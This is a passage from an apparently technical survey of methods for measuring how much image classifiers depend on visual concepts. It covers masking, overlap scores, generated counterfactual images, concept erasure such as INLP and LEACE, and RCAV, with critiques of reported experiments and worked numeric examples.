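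Retrieving faces from other collections reduced the correlation to 0.571 with one collection and 0.463 with another, UTKFace. UTKFace photographs are cropped so tightly that hats and necklaces are often out of frame, but the method still retrieves the 50 closest matches for "necklace" and covers part of each, whether or not it shows a necklace.

### The planted shortcut

The researchers acknowledge that the similarity between the method and the reference might inflate the correlations, so they ran a second experiment. They added a block of solid colour at a fixed position in the training images, with a different colour for each class. They made eleven versions of the training data, with the block in 0% to 100% of the images in steps of 10%, and trained a separate classifier on each.

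As the block becomes more common, a classifier can rely on it more and on real concepts less. Its accuracy on images without the block should then fall, and so should the attributions of the real concepts. The researchers averaged the absolute attributions of all 26 CelebA concepts, or all 103 COCO-Stuff concepts, and correlated this average with the classifiers' dependence on the block. A positive correlation means that attributions fell as dependence on the block grew. The correlation was 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, compared with 0.27 and −0.42 for TCAV. None of the PCBMs had a positive correlation on both datasets.

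According to the text, the researchers correlated the attributions with accuracy on clean images at four shortcut rates, but the table's caption describes a correlation with the gap between clean and shortcut accuracy at eleven rates. The reported p-values fit eleven rates, because a correlation of 0.85 over four points would not be statistically significant.

This experiment answers part of the objection, because it checks the method against accuracy, which is measured without masking. It shows that the method's attributions shrink overall when a network stops using the real content of its images. But the result is a single average over all concepts, so it doesn't test whether the method ranks them correctly, and the ranking is what users are supposed to read. A classifier that relies only on the coloured block would probably respond less to any edit elsewhere, so a method that covered random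 patches might pass as well. The researchers also do not report whether hiding the block itself would have given it a high attribution.

In any case, the test is a poor match for TCAV. TCAV's score doesn't depend on the size of the derivatives, so it won't necessarily fall when they all become smaller.

### Captions and crop fields

*Hide and Seek* also works on models that are not classifiers, because it needs only a number to compare before and after hiding a concept. The researchers applied it to ten captioning models, scoring each caption by the total probability of its male words minus that of its female words. Ties were among the 20 most male-leaning concepts for nine of the models, and cakes were among the 20 most female-leaning for seven. Earlier studies with labelled data had found similar biases. The researchers ignored captions without gendered words, which could exclude images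 in which hiding a tie changed "a man" to "a person".

They also tested PRUE, a model that finds the boundaries of crop fields from two satellite images, one from planting season and one from harvest. Hiding areas of "complex cultivation" in either image alone had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large effect. The researchers conclude that PRUE has learned that these areas look different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that either image provides enough evidence, as with the two-input network above. An analyst who hid the areas in only one image would have wrongly concluded that the concept didn't matter.

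### Concepts that a mask cannot isolate

The researchers advise against listing near-synonyms such as "dog" and "canine", because SigLIP may produce similar vectors for different concepts, and making the vectors perpendicular does not always separate them. They also say the method cannot test concepts that have no location, such as lighting or happiness, because there is nothing to cover. A paste test has the same difficulty with lighting.

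Many concepts that occupy a particular part of an image can't be hidden without hiding other things in the same place. The paper's main example is a classifier that predicts whether a face is male, tested for its reliance on smiling. Covering the mouth hides the smile, but it also hides any lipstick or moustache, so any of them may be the cause if the classifier's probability for "male" changes. A covered mouth is also different from a mouth that isn't smiling, so the test cannot show what the classifier would have predicted for the same person with a neutral expression.

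### Overlap scores

Some methods measure how well the regions that matter for the decision match the regions associated with the concept, rather than trying to change the concept alone. *CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) divides an image into small areas of similar colour and creates many versions with random areas masked. It records the class score and TCAV's derivative for the concept in each version. A linear model then gives each area a weight for its influence on the class score, and a second linear model does the same for the derivative.

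The correlation $\gamma$ between the two sets of weights measures the overlap. Multiplying it by the derivative for the whole image gives the Concept Dependency Score:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_C(x) = \gamma \cdot S_{C,k,l}(x)$$

The product can be ambiguous. A correlation of 0.5 and a derivative of 0.4 give a score of 0.2, but so do a correlation of −0.5 and a derivative of −0.4. In the second case, the regions do not match and a step towards the concept lowers the class score.

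Shukla and colleagues compared the average scores with TCAV's on zebra photographs. In their table, grassland scored higher than stripes in GoogLeNet (0.26 to 0.17) and ResNet (0.26 to 0.23), while stripes scored higher in InceptionNet (0.45 to 0.21). But they write that stripes had the highest score in GoogLeNet and ResNet, and that grassland mattered more in InceptionNet. TCAV ranked stripes above grassland in all three networks. The results therefore give little support to the claim that the two measures follow a similar trend, and even agreement with TCAV would not have ruled out confounding.

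Shukla (2025) acknowledges in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* that overlap shows only an association. If the regions for smiling and skin colour largely coincide, both concepts may score highly even if the classifier uses just one of them. Covering the face would not separate them, because the mask would hide both. To tell them apart, an analyst needs an edit that changes the expression but not the skin.

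## Generating a counterfactual image

Some visual concepts can't be cut out of one image and pasted into another, so researchers test them by using a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images, to redraw the picture with only the concept changed. A smile, for example, moves the cheeks and narrows the eyes. Age and weather are even harder to transfer this way, because ageing changes the skin, hair and jawline together, and rain changes the light, road and sky.

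*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three-step procedure. In the abduction step, a network infers from the image everything that the named attributes don't determine, such as the pose and the person's identity. In the action step, the analyst changes the attribute under test. In the prediction step, the generator produces a new image from the inferred information and the changed attribute. The analyst can then run the classifier on both images, as in a paste test.

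### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use "counterfactual" in two senses. In the first, the analyst changes a chosen concept and checks whether the classifier's output changes. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2024) describes a method of this kind, which adds or removes a possible shortcut, such as a pacemaker in a test of a heart-disease classifier. In the second, the analyst chooses a new label and looks for the smallest change to the image that produces it.

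In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026), Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues search for the smallest change that alters a classifier's label. They start with an image that the classifier labels healthy and find the most similar image that it labels diseased. They have already blanked out parts of the diseased image in many combinations to find which pixels are enough for its label. They place a small rectangle at the location of those pixels in the healthy image and gradually move the pixel values inside it towards those of the diseased image. If the label doesn't change before the image has moved too far from the original, they try a larger rectangle. Finally, they smooth the edges.

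The tests used 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. The best version of the method changed the label of 85% of the brain scans under a fairly strict limit on how different the new image could look, and 67% of the skin photographs under a looser limit. Generative methods changed more of the skin labels when larger changes were allowed, but they often altered much of the picture.

An analyst who wants to measure how much a concept affects a classifier has to choose the concept in advance, because a search for the smallest change that flips the label may alter something else. Suppose that adding cotton-wool spots would raise a network's "diseased" logit by 2, but slightly darkening one corner would be enough to change the label. The search would return the dark corner, and the analyst would learn nothing about the spots. Kelly and colleagues want to find such corners, because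 a network that labels a healthy scan diseased after a harmless change has a fault that doctors should know about.

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) combines the two ideas. It searches for an edit that changes the classifier's output, but the edit can only strengthen or weaken named attributes. This makes the result easier to describe than a patch of altered pixels. But if the edit changes several attributes, it doesn't show how much each one contributed to the new output.

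### Two estimators of the concept effect

Goyal and colleagues used a generator to estimate the concept effect in images they could not redraw exactly. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the vector back into an image. Both networks also receive the concept label and the class label, so the latent vector should only need to describe the rest of the image.

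One estimator, Dec-CaCE, uses only the decoder:

1. Draw a random latent vector $z$ and choose a class label $l$.
2. Decode $z$ twice, once with the concept on and once with it off.
3. Run the classifier $f$ on both generated images and subtract the second score from the first.
4. Repeat with many random vectors and average the differences.

If $D$ is the decoder, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f\big(D(z_i, 1, l)\big) - f\big(D(z_i, 0, l)\big)\right]$$

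The other estimator, EncDec-CaCE, starts with a real image $x_i$. The encoder infers a latent vector $z_i$ from the image and its labels, and the decoder draws a new image from $z_i$ with the concept flipped. For an image that has the concept, the effect is

$$f(x_i) - f\big(D(z_i, 0, l_i)\big)$$

and for an image without it, the generated image's score comes first. This estimator gives a result for each real image, such as the effects of eyeglasses on single faces. However, it compares a photograph with a generated image, so the difference can include the effect of generation itself. An analyst could reduce this problem by also decoding $z_i$ with the concept unchanged and comparing the two generated images, much as a control patch corrects a paste test.

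Goyal and colleagues checked both estimators on bathroom and shower scenes into which they had pasted an object, so they knew the true effect of the object on the classifier's "bathroom" score:

| Object in bathrooms / showers | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 |
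| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 |

At the 99/1 split, the decoder alone gave 0.651 against a true effect of 0.694, while encoding and decoding gave 0.345, about half the true effect. EncDec-CaCE also ranked two classifiers in the wrong order, giving a smaller effect at 95/5 than at 99/50 although the true effect was almost twice as large at 95/5. It also underestimated the effect on the coloured bars, giving 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. On coloured digits, though, both estimators were within about 0.005 of the true effect.

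The estimates may be low because the encoder stores information about the object in the latent vector $z_i$, so the decoder can still draw traces of the object after the analyst switches the label off. A random latent vector does not come from a picture with the object, so it contains no such information. Poor image quality is a less likely explanation, because it should harm Dec-CaCE, which uses two generated images, at least as much.

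In all three of these datasets, the main confounder was the class. The generator received the class label as an input, so holding that label fixed removed most of the confounding. Dec-CaCE's good results therefore do not show how well it works when the confounder is unlabelled, which is the usual problem with photographs.

### A second generator as the reference

Goyal and colleagues also tested the effect of blond hair on classifiers that distinguish women from men in CelebA. They could not photograph the same people with different hair to measure the true effect, so they changed the hair colour with StarGAN, another generator, and treated its result as the reference.

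When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training photographs were blond, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.523, EncDec-CaCE gave 0.513 and Dec-CaCE gave 0.585, while the observed difference was 0.752. EncDec-CaCE was within 0.01 of StarGAN at all five splits tested.

The agreement between EncDec-CaCE and the StarGAN figure is weak evidence that either is accurate, because the researchers calculated both by editing real photographs and comparing the scores. If both generators left traces of the old hair colour, or both added makeup along with blond hair, the figures would agree and both be wrong. EncDec-CaCE came closest to the StarGAN figure here, but it had found only half of the effect in the pasted scenes, where the true effect was known. The figures suggest that the observed difference is too large, but they cannot show by how much.

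### When the context changes with the concept

The main objection to generated counterfactuals is that the generator learns from confounded data too. If most of its training photographs with cars also contain bicycles, it may add a bicycle when asked for a car. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this risk and expect their generator to reduce confounding but not eliminate it.

The earlier invented classifier, which adds 0.1 to its score for a car and 0.6 for a bicycle, shows how much this matters. Suppose that switching the car on makes the generator add a bicycle in a share $q$ of the images. The estimated effect of the car is then

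$$0.1 + 0.6q$$

A perfect edit has $q = 0$ and gives the correct effect of 0.1. A generator that copies the training data would draw bicycles in 90% of the images with cars and 10% of those without, so $q = 0.8$ and the estimate is 0.58. This equals the observed difference, so the generator would have brought back all of the confounding that the test was supposed to remove, though its images could still look perfectly realistic.

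Such errors appear in practice. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows faces that an earlier method, ACE, had changed from "young" to "old". Some of the women ended up with dark patches on their chins, which the paper attributes to the link between beards and age among men. Parafita and Vitrià warn that a generator may fail to add a moustache to a woman, or may first remove features that it associates with women.

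Some researchers want other attributes to change too. Alipour and colleagues present the extra changes in their edited faces as a sign of realism. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) describes a generator that uses a graph of which attributes cause which, so that changing one attribute also updates those it causes. This suits a test of the attribute's total effect, provided the graph is correct. If a generator adds beards to women because old men have them, it is following a correlation in the data that a causal graph should not include.

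### Attribute amplification

A generator can change the context even when the attributes are unrelated. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues found this in chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They changed each patient's sex, race or disease status (the disease was pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs) and treated the three as independent. They then used separate networks to predict each attribute from the edited images.

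On real X-rays, the disease predictor had an AUC of 94.2%. On images generated to change only the patient's sex, its AUC rose to 97.8%. The generator had apparently also made diseased patients look more diseased and healthy patients look healthier, an effect called attribute amplification. Similarly, changing the disease raised the AUC for race from 93.8% to 97.3%. An analyst who used these images to test a disease classifier could find an effect of sex even if the classifier ignored sex.

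The cause was a training step meant to make the generator apply the requested edits. Without it, the generator often failed to make the requested change, and the disease predictor's AUC on images with an edited disease status was only 70.6%. The step rewarded the generator when a predictor recognised every attribute with confidence, including those that should have stayed the same. If the predictor gave a patient with mild effusion a disease probability of 0.65, the training pushed this towards 1 while changing the patient's race.

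The researchers solved most of the problem by using the predictor's original output as the target for every unchanged attribute, so an output of 0.65 should stay at 0.65. When they edited the sex in an X-ray, the edits still worked, and the disease AUC was 94.5%, close to its value on real X-rays.

Newer generators have a related problem. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step. To edit a picture, the analyst uses the model to turn it into noise and then removes the noise again with a changed description. Because the change is often too weak, most systems use guidance, which exaggerates the influence of the description. If $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the noise that the model predicts without a description and $\epsilon_c$ is its prediction with one, the guided prediction is

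$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \omega\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

A weight $\omega$ above 1 strengthens the requested change, but it also strengthens everything else in the description. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which the model was supposed to add only a smile to a face, but with strong guidance it also made the person look older and added glasses. In breast X-rays, changing the tissue density also added circular skin markers.

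They propose splitting the description into groups, each with its own weight $\omega_m$:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \sum_m \omega_m\,(\epsilon_{c^{(m)}} - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The analyst can then use a high weight for the attribute under test and a normal weight for the others. In an experiment that changed the sex of patients in chest X-rays, the AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same rose by 0.6 points with this method, 10.7 points with ordinary guidance, and 5.7 points with the earlier remedy. The rise was much smaller in the earlier remedy's own paper, but the two experiments had different setups.

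Separate weights help only with attributes that someone has labelled and put in the right group. Glasses were not among the three attributes in the description of the smiling face, so no weight applied to them directly. They may have come with the older appearance, and if so, keeping the age stable would help. But an analyst can't count on such a link for every unlabelled part of the context.

### Checking the generated images

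When nobody has a photograph of the person with the other hair colour, researchers can still check whether a generator follows rules that any correct counterfactual must follow. Monteiro and colleagues turned three such rules into measurements. They write the generator as a function $F(x, a, a^*)$ that takes an image $x$, its current attributes $a$ and the desired attributes $a^*$:

- **Composition:** asking for no change should return the same image, so $F(x, a, a) = x$. The test repeats this empty edit several times and measures how far the image drifts.
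- **Reversibility:** changing an attribute and then changing it back should restore the original, so $F(F(x, a, a^*), a^*, a) = x$.
- **Effectiveness:** the new image should have the requested attributes. The test uses a separate network or program to read them from the image.

The tests are hard to interpret separately. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) notes that a useless generator that always returns the original image has perfect composition and reversibility. *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* makes a similar objection to scores based on the distance between the original and edited images, which often favour images that have barely changed. Reversibility can also be too strict. A generator that removes a beard has to fill in the chin underneath, and may then lack the information to restore the same beard.

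Measuring effectiveness would reveal a generator that leaves the image unchanged, but *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls effectiveness typically the hardest of the three to measure without bias. The network that predicts the attributes from the image may use shortcuts itself. If it predicts old age partly from grey hair, an edit that only turns the hair grey will count as successful. Monteiro and colleagues suggest training the network on resampled data in which the attributes are independent, but this works only if every combination of attributes occurs in the data.

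A generator could pass all three tests and still confound the concept effect. Suppose it adds a beard whenever it makes a face older and removes the beard when it makes the face younger again. An empty edit changes nothing, the reverse edit restores the original face, and the age is as requested. The analyst has to check the attributes that should not have changed to notice the beard. *Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adapts a text-to-image diffusion model to edit faces, includes such checks for age, gender, beards and baldness. Like statistical adjustment, these checks can cover only attributes that someone has labeled.

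### Restricting and filtering the edits

One way to protect the context is to allow changes only in a chosen region. If $\tilde{x}$ is the generated image and the mask $m$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the analyst can combine it with the original:

$$x' = m \odot \tilde{x} + (1 - m) \odot x$$

Every pixel outside the region then stays exactly the same, so changing the hair colour cannot alter the mouth or the background. Kelly and colleagues let a doctor restrict the search in this way, for example to one anatomical structure. In *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, Xia, Sinclair and colleagues instead use a network that outlines organs to train the generator to make local changes, such as a change in the area of the left lung. This makes the rest of the X-ray more likely to stay the same but doesn't guarantee it.

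Restricting the edit to a region helps little with rain or age, which affect most of the picture. The context can also change inside the region. A generator restricted to the mouth could add lipstick along with a smile, and the dark patches on the women's chins would have fitted inside any mask large enough for ageing a face. The edit may also leave a visible edge at the region's boundary, so the test still needs a control in which the generator redraws the region without changing the concept.

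The other common-sense remedy is to discard failed edits, keeping a pair of images only if separate networks show that the concept changed and the other labelled attributes did not. The classifier under test must not be used for this check. Otherwise the analyst might discard edits because they didn't change its output, which would exaggerate the effect.

Filtering can also change which images the result describes. Suppose making the hair grey raises an age classifier's score by 0.5 for men and 0.2 for women, and the collection has equal numbers of each. The average effect is 0.35. If 80% of the edits of men pass the check but only 40% of those of women, the average over the remaining images is

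$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2}{0.8 + 0.4} = 0.40$$

The analyst can correct this by giving men and women equal weight again, but not if the edits fail for reasons nobody recorded. A report should therefore give the number of discarded edits and the kinds of image they came from.

### Editing by written instruction

With current image editors, an analyst can describe a change in words. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano used one to remove concepts from photographs in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (May 2026). They matched each of 41 concepts to an ImageNet class, such as stripes to zebras, and asked OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 to remove the concept completely while keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible. For example, it had to remove the grass, the plastic or the spherical shape from pictures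 of golf balls.

They ran four classifiers on the images before and after the edit. They also measured the concept's importance with Visual-TCAV, a version of TCAV that accounts for the size of the influence. The fall in importance and the fall in class probability had a rank correlation of 0.656, which they treat as evidence that the removals worked.

The correlation suggests that the edits did something relevant, but it does not show that they changed only the concept. An edit that damaged the whole golf ball could lower both the importance of plastic and the probability of "golf ball". Some requests are also hard to carry out cleanly. It is unclear, for example, what a golf ball that is not spherical should look like. Checking the other attributes, or making a second edit that removed something irrelevant, would have been more informative.

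The same researchers tested whether generated pictures could replace the photographs that define a concept for TCAV. Vectors from generated and real pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to 0.59, depending on which of three generators they used. The generated pictures of a concept also resembled one another more than the real ones did, so they probably missed some of the concept's variety. When the editor removed a concept from the class photographs, the concept's measured importance fell by an average of 0.031 with vectors from real pictures, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated ones. Even convincing generated pictures are therefore a poor substitute for real ones here.

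### Agents that choose and run the edits

Analysts can also leave the choice of edits to an AI agent. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built from a language model that can view images and write short programs. The agent looks at the pictures that give a classifier its highest scores, guesses which attribute matters, and generates or edits images to test the guess. It then checks its conclusion by generating new images of the object with and without the attribute. If the two sets' scores do not differ enough, it revises its explanation and starts again. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

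The agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. An analyst might not have thought to test either concept. Li and colleagues also tried the agent on ten artificial models, each with two planted dependencies. It found both dependencies in 80% of the models that required the two attributes together, but in only 20% of those for which either attribute was enough. In the latter case, it probably stopped after finding one, and a human analyst could easily make the same mistake.

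The agent's final check compares two sets of separately generated pictures, and the prompts let everything except the attribute vary, so it does not measure a concept effect. Pictures of teachers in classrooms may contain more blackboards and children than pictures of teachers elsewhere, and these could cause the difference in scores. The agent's conclusions are best treated as hypotheses to test with matched pairs of images. Li and colleagues add that biases in the language model may limit the range of explanations, and that poor generated images make rare concepts harder to test.

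### Separating the concept from the cost of regeneration

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, November 2026) shows how an analyst can check whether the generator itself has produced the effect. The researchers tested systems that look for unusual events, such as robberies, in security footage. These detectors use features, which are lists of numbers that another network has extracted from the video, instead of reading pixels directly. The researchers therefore regenerated the features with a diffusion model, guided by a graph of who is in the scene, what they do and what happens as a result. They then removed part of the graph, regenerated the features again and measured how much worse the detector performed.

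They used two controls. Regenerating the features with the complete graph changed the AUC of six detectors by at most 0.30 points on their main dataset, so regeneration itself had almost no effect. Removing the chains of events that led to an outcome lowered AUC by 4.23 to 6.78 points. The second control, removing the same number of random items from the graph, changed AUC by between −1.13 and 1.45 points, although it changed the features by about as much. The detectors were therefore responding to which items were missing, not just to the size of the change.

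Both controls would work for images too. The analyst can redraw a face without changing its hair colour, and can make an irrelevant change of similar size, such as a new shirt colour. If either changes the score as much as grey hair does, the result is weak evidence that grey hair itself affects the score.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev also trained a generator to make the features differ when the important events were missing. This generator failed the comparison with random removals, because removing the important events had a clearly larger effect in only one of the six detectors and a smaller effect in two. A generator trained to produce a contrast can therefore create the result that the analyst is trying to measure.

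Their successful version still needed some training of this kind, but in the network that summarises the graph rather than in the generator. Without it, removing the important events had no more effect than removing random ones. The graphs also depended on which model described the training videos, and different models often connected different events. The researchers therefore interpret the fall in performance as dependence on the content the graph describes, not as the effect of removing a concept.

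## Erasing or adding a concept inside the network

An analyst who can read and change a network's activations can leave the photograph as it is and alter the concept partway through the computation. The early layers process the image as usual, the analyst edits the activations at one layer, and the later layers turn the result into a score. In the notation used for TCAV, an edit $r$ at layer $l$ changes the score of image $x$ by

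$$h_{l,k}\big(g_l(x)\big) - h_{l,k}\big(r(g_l(x))\big)$$

This method requires labelled examples of the concept and full access to the network, but no insert, mask or generator. It therefore also works for concepts such as lighting, which cannot be cut out of an image or covered.

Removing a concept this way is called concept erasure. The term also refers to altering a text-to-image generator so that it stops, for example, imitating a particular artist's style. The erasure described here instead leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and tests whether the classifier uses the concept.

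### Projecting out directions

The simplest erasure uses one concept vector $v$, scaled to length 1. The product $v \cdot z$ gives the position of the activations $z$ along that direction, and the analyst subtracts this part:

$$z' = z - (v \cdot z)\,v$$

If the next step is a linear output with weights $w$, the logit falls by $(v \cdot z)(w \cdot v)$. Erasure then has no effect when $w$ and $v$ are perpendicular. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a linear output, several other measures of reliance, including gradients, are zero in the same cases as the effect of erasure.

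One projection may leave part of the concept behind. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the step. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out that classifier's weight vector $w_1$, trains a new classifier on what remains, and continues until the newest one does no better than chance. After $k$ rounds,

$$z' = P_k \cdots P_2 P_1 z, \qquad P_i = I - \frac{w_i w_i^\top}{\|w_i\|^2}$$

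Each round removes a whole dimension, along with anything else the network stores there. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids much of this loss. It finds the smallest average change to the activations that makes the concept impossible to predict linearly. For a concept that is either present or absent, the solution is

$$z' = z - d\;\frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}$$

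where $d$ is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it, $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. LEACE moves each image along $d$, by an amount that takes those correlations into account.

An example with four images and a layer of two activations shows the difference. A linear classifier can perfectly separate the images with the concept from those without it, because the first activation minus the second is 2 with the concept and 0 without it.

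| Concept | Original | After one projection | After two (INLP) | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Absent | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Present | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Present | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

The classifier with the widest margin has weights proportional to (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves the four points on a diagonal line, where the two groups still have different means, (0, 0) and (1, 1). A new classifier can still get three of the four images right. INLP then projects out the new classifier's direction too, which moves all four images to (0, 0). LEACE instead moves the images without the concept one unit to the right and those with it one unit to the left. The two groups then coincide, but the two images within each group remain distinct.

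### What LEACE guarantees

After LEACE, both groups have the same mean activation, so no linear predictor trained with the usual loss functions can do better than a constant guess, at least on the images used to fit the erasure. The means may differ slightly on new images.

The guarantee does not cover non-linear predictors. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with the concept and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) without it. Both means are already (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. Yet two ordinary network units can recover the concept:

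$$\max(0,\ z_1 + z_2) + \max(0,\ -z_1 - z_2)$$

equals 2 for every image with the concept and 0 for every image without it. The next layer can thus make the concept linearly readable again.

Fel and colleagues observed this in a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the kind of bird. They applied LEACE at the ninth layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer. A newly trained linear probe could then barely detect the background at that layer, with an AUC of 0.59, but a non-linear probe reached more than 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. The network was still training while the erasure was in place, so it could have learned a way around it. A classifier that has finished training can't do this, though it may already store some information non-linearly.

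Erasing a concept with LEACE also does not guarantee that the decision will change. The network may never have used the concept, or another cue may be enough to produce the same label.

### How confounding returns

An erased direction can contain the context as well as the concept. For example, the last hidden layer of the invented retinal network that responds only to bleeding could have one activation for spots and one for bleeding, each 1 when the lesion is present and 0 otherwise. The "diseased" logit would be three times the bleeding activation. As before, bleeding appears in 90% of images with spots and 30% of images without them. Subtracting the mean activations of the images without spots from those of the images with spots gives $d = (1, 0.6)$.

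The analyst then projects this "spots" direction out of the activations for a photograph that has spots and no bleeding. They change from (1, 0) to about (0.26, −0.44), and the logit falls from 0 to −1.32, so spots appear to matter a great deal even though the network ignores them.

LEACE has the same problem. With a linear output, the average logit is $w \cdot d$ higher for photographs with the concept than for those without it, and LEACE at the last hidden layer reduces this observed difference to zero. If half of the photographs have spots, the averages of 2.7 and 0.9 both become 1.8. The entire difference was due to bleeding, so an analyst who credited the change to spots would be no better off than one who had never intervened.

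The remedy is to estimate the direction from images in which the context stays the same. Fel and colleagues photographed nothing new for this. They put 64 birds on both land and water backgrounds, and averaged the difference in activations within each pair:

$$v = \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|}, \qquad \delta = E\left[z_{\text{water}} - z_{\text{land}}\right]$$

Both images in a pair show the same bird, so the kind of bird cannot affect the average. In the retinal example, pasting spots into photographs would give the direction (1, 0), and projecting it out would leave the logit unchanged. But an analyst who can make such pairs can also measure the concept's effect without erasure, by running the classifier on them. Erasure then adds information about where in the network the concept has its effect. Pairs also cannot separate two concepts that the network stores along the same direction.

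### Erasing random directions

Removing dimensions can harm a classifier whatever they contain. Elazar and colleagues controlled for this in 2021 in amnesic probing, a test for language models. They used INLP to erase a property, such as a word's part of speech, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They then compared this with the effect of erasing the same number of random directions. If erasing 20 concept directions lowers an image classifier's logit by 1.2 on average and erasing 20 random ones lowers it by 0.1, the loss of dimensions alone explains little of the effect.

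This control can be too mild. In a layer with 768 activations, erasing one random direction removes on average 1/768 of the squared length of the activation vector, so erasing 20 removes only 2.6%. Erasing the directions that a classifier finds for a concept may remove much more. A stricter control would change the activations by as much as the concept erasure does. Similarly, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev checked that their random removals altered the video features about as much as the removals they were testing.

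Comparing a concept direction with random directions doesn't correct for confounding, however the random directions are chosen. The mixed direction in the retinal example would easily pass this test, because a random direction in a large layer would rarely contain as much of the bleeding signal.

### Stepping along the concept vector

The analyst can also add a concept. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, proposed Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), which replace TCAV's infinitesimal step with a large one. They train a logistic regression to separate the concept's images from those of other concepts, take its weights $V_C$ as the concept vector, and compute

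$$s_{C,k}(x) = p_k\left(g_l(x) + \alpha \frac{V_C}{\|V_C\|}\right) - p_k\big(g_l(x)\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ that the later layers produce. The experiments used a step size of $\alpha = 10$. If the step raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.75, the image's score is 0.15. Because the later layers actually process the changed activations, the score includes their non-linear behaviour.

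For a whole class, RCAV takes the share of images with a score of at least zero and subtracts 0.5. Like TCAV, this discards the size of the effect. It also counts an exact zero as positive, so a network that never reacted to the concept would get the maximum class score of 0.5. A significance test guards against this. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the concept labels, fit a vector to the shuffled data, and repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of these vectors whose class score is at least as far from zero as the real vector's. If the network never reacted, every shuffled vector would also score 0.5, and the result would not be significant.

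They checked the test on pairs of concept and class that seemed unrelated: colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". Under TCAV's t-test, all of these concepts were significant. Under the shuffling test, 5% of the colours and 13% of the textures were significant, and none were after a correction for the number of tests. The shuffled vectors' scores do not follow a normal distribution, and the t-test underestimates how much they vary. Nobody measured whether the network ignored colour in aprons, so some of the presumed false positives may have been real effects.

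Two further experiments had better reference values because the researchers could edit the images. In one, they added textures to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. In training, T-shirts always had spirals and other shirts had zigzags. The reference was the change in the network's prediction when they shifted a T-shirt's texture 10% of the way from spirals to zigzags. In the other, they raised the contrast of cancerous tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes, trained a network on the edited images, and measured how much its predictions changed when the contrast changed by 3%.

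They then took pairs of images and checked how often each method correctly identified the one with the greater sensitivity. Guessing would give 50%:

| Test | RCAV | TCAV's derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Textured clothes | 64% | 53% |
| Tissue contrast | 92% | 45% |

RCAV did very well on contrast and only modestly on texture. Both concepts are easy to change in the image itself, so these tests provide little evidence of how RCAV performs on concepts that are hard to edit, for which it would be most useful.

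The score also doesn't measure the effect of a concept being present rather than absent. The step has the same length for every concept, even if a real example would shift the activations by a different amount. An analyst could instead use the average distance between images with and without the concept. The direction may be wrong as well. In the table of four images, the concept shifts the activations by (2, 0), but the best separating classifier has weights proportional to (1, −1). A step along those weights also lowers the second activation, which the concept does not change on average. When Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to ignore the background, using the difference between means as the direction gave about 90% accuracy on the worst-performing group of birds, compared with about 80% using a logistic regression's weights from the same balanced images.

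### Replacing a cue layer by layer

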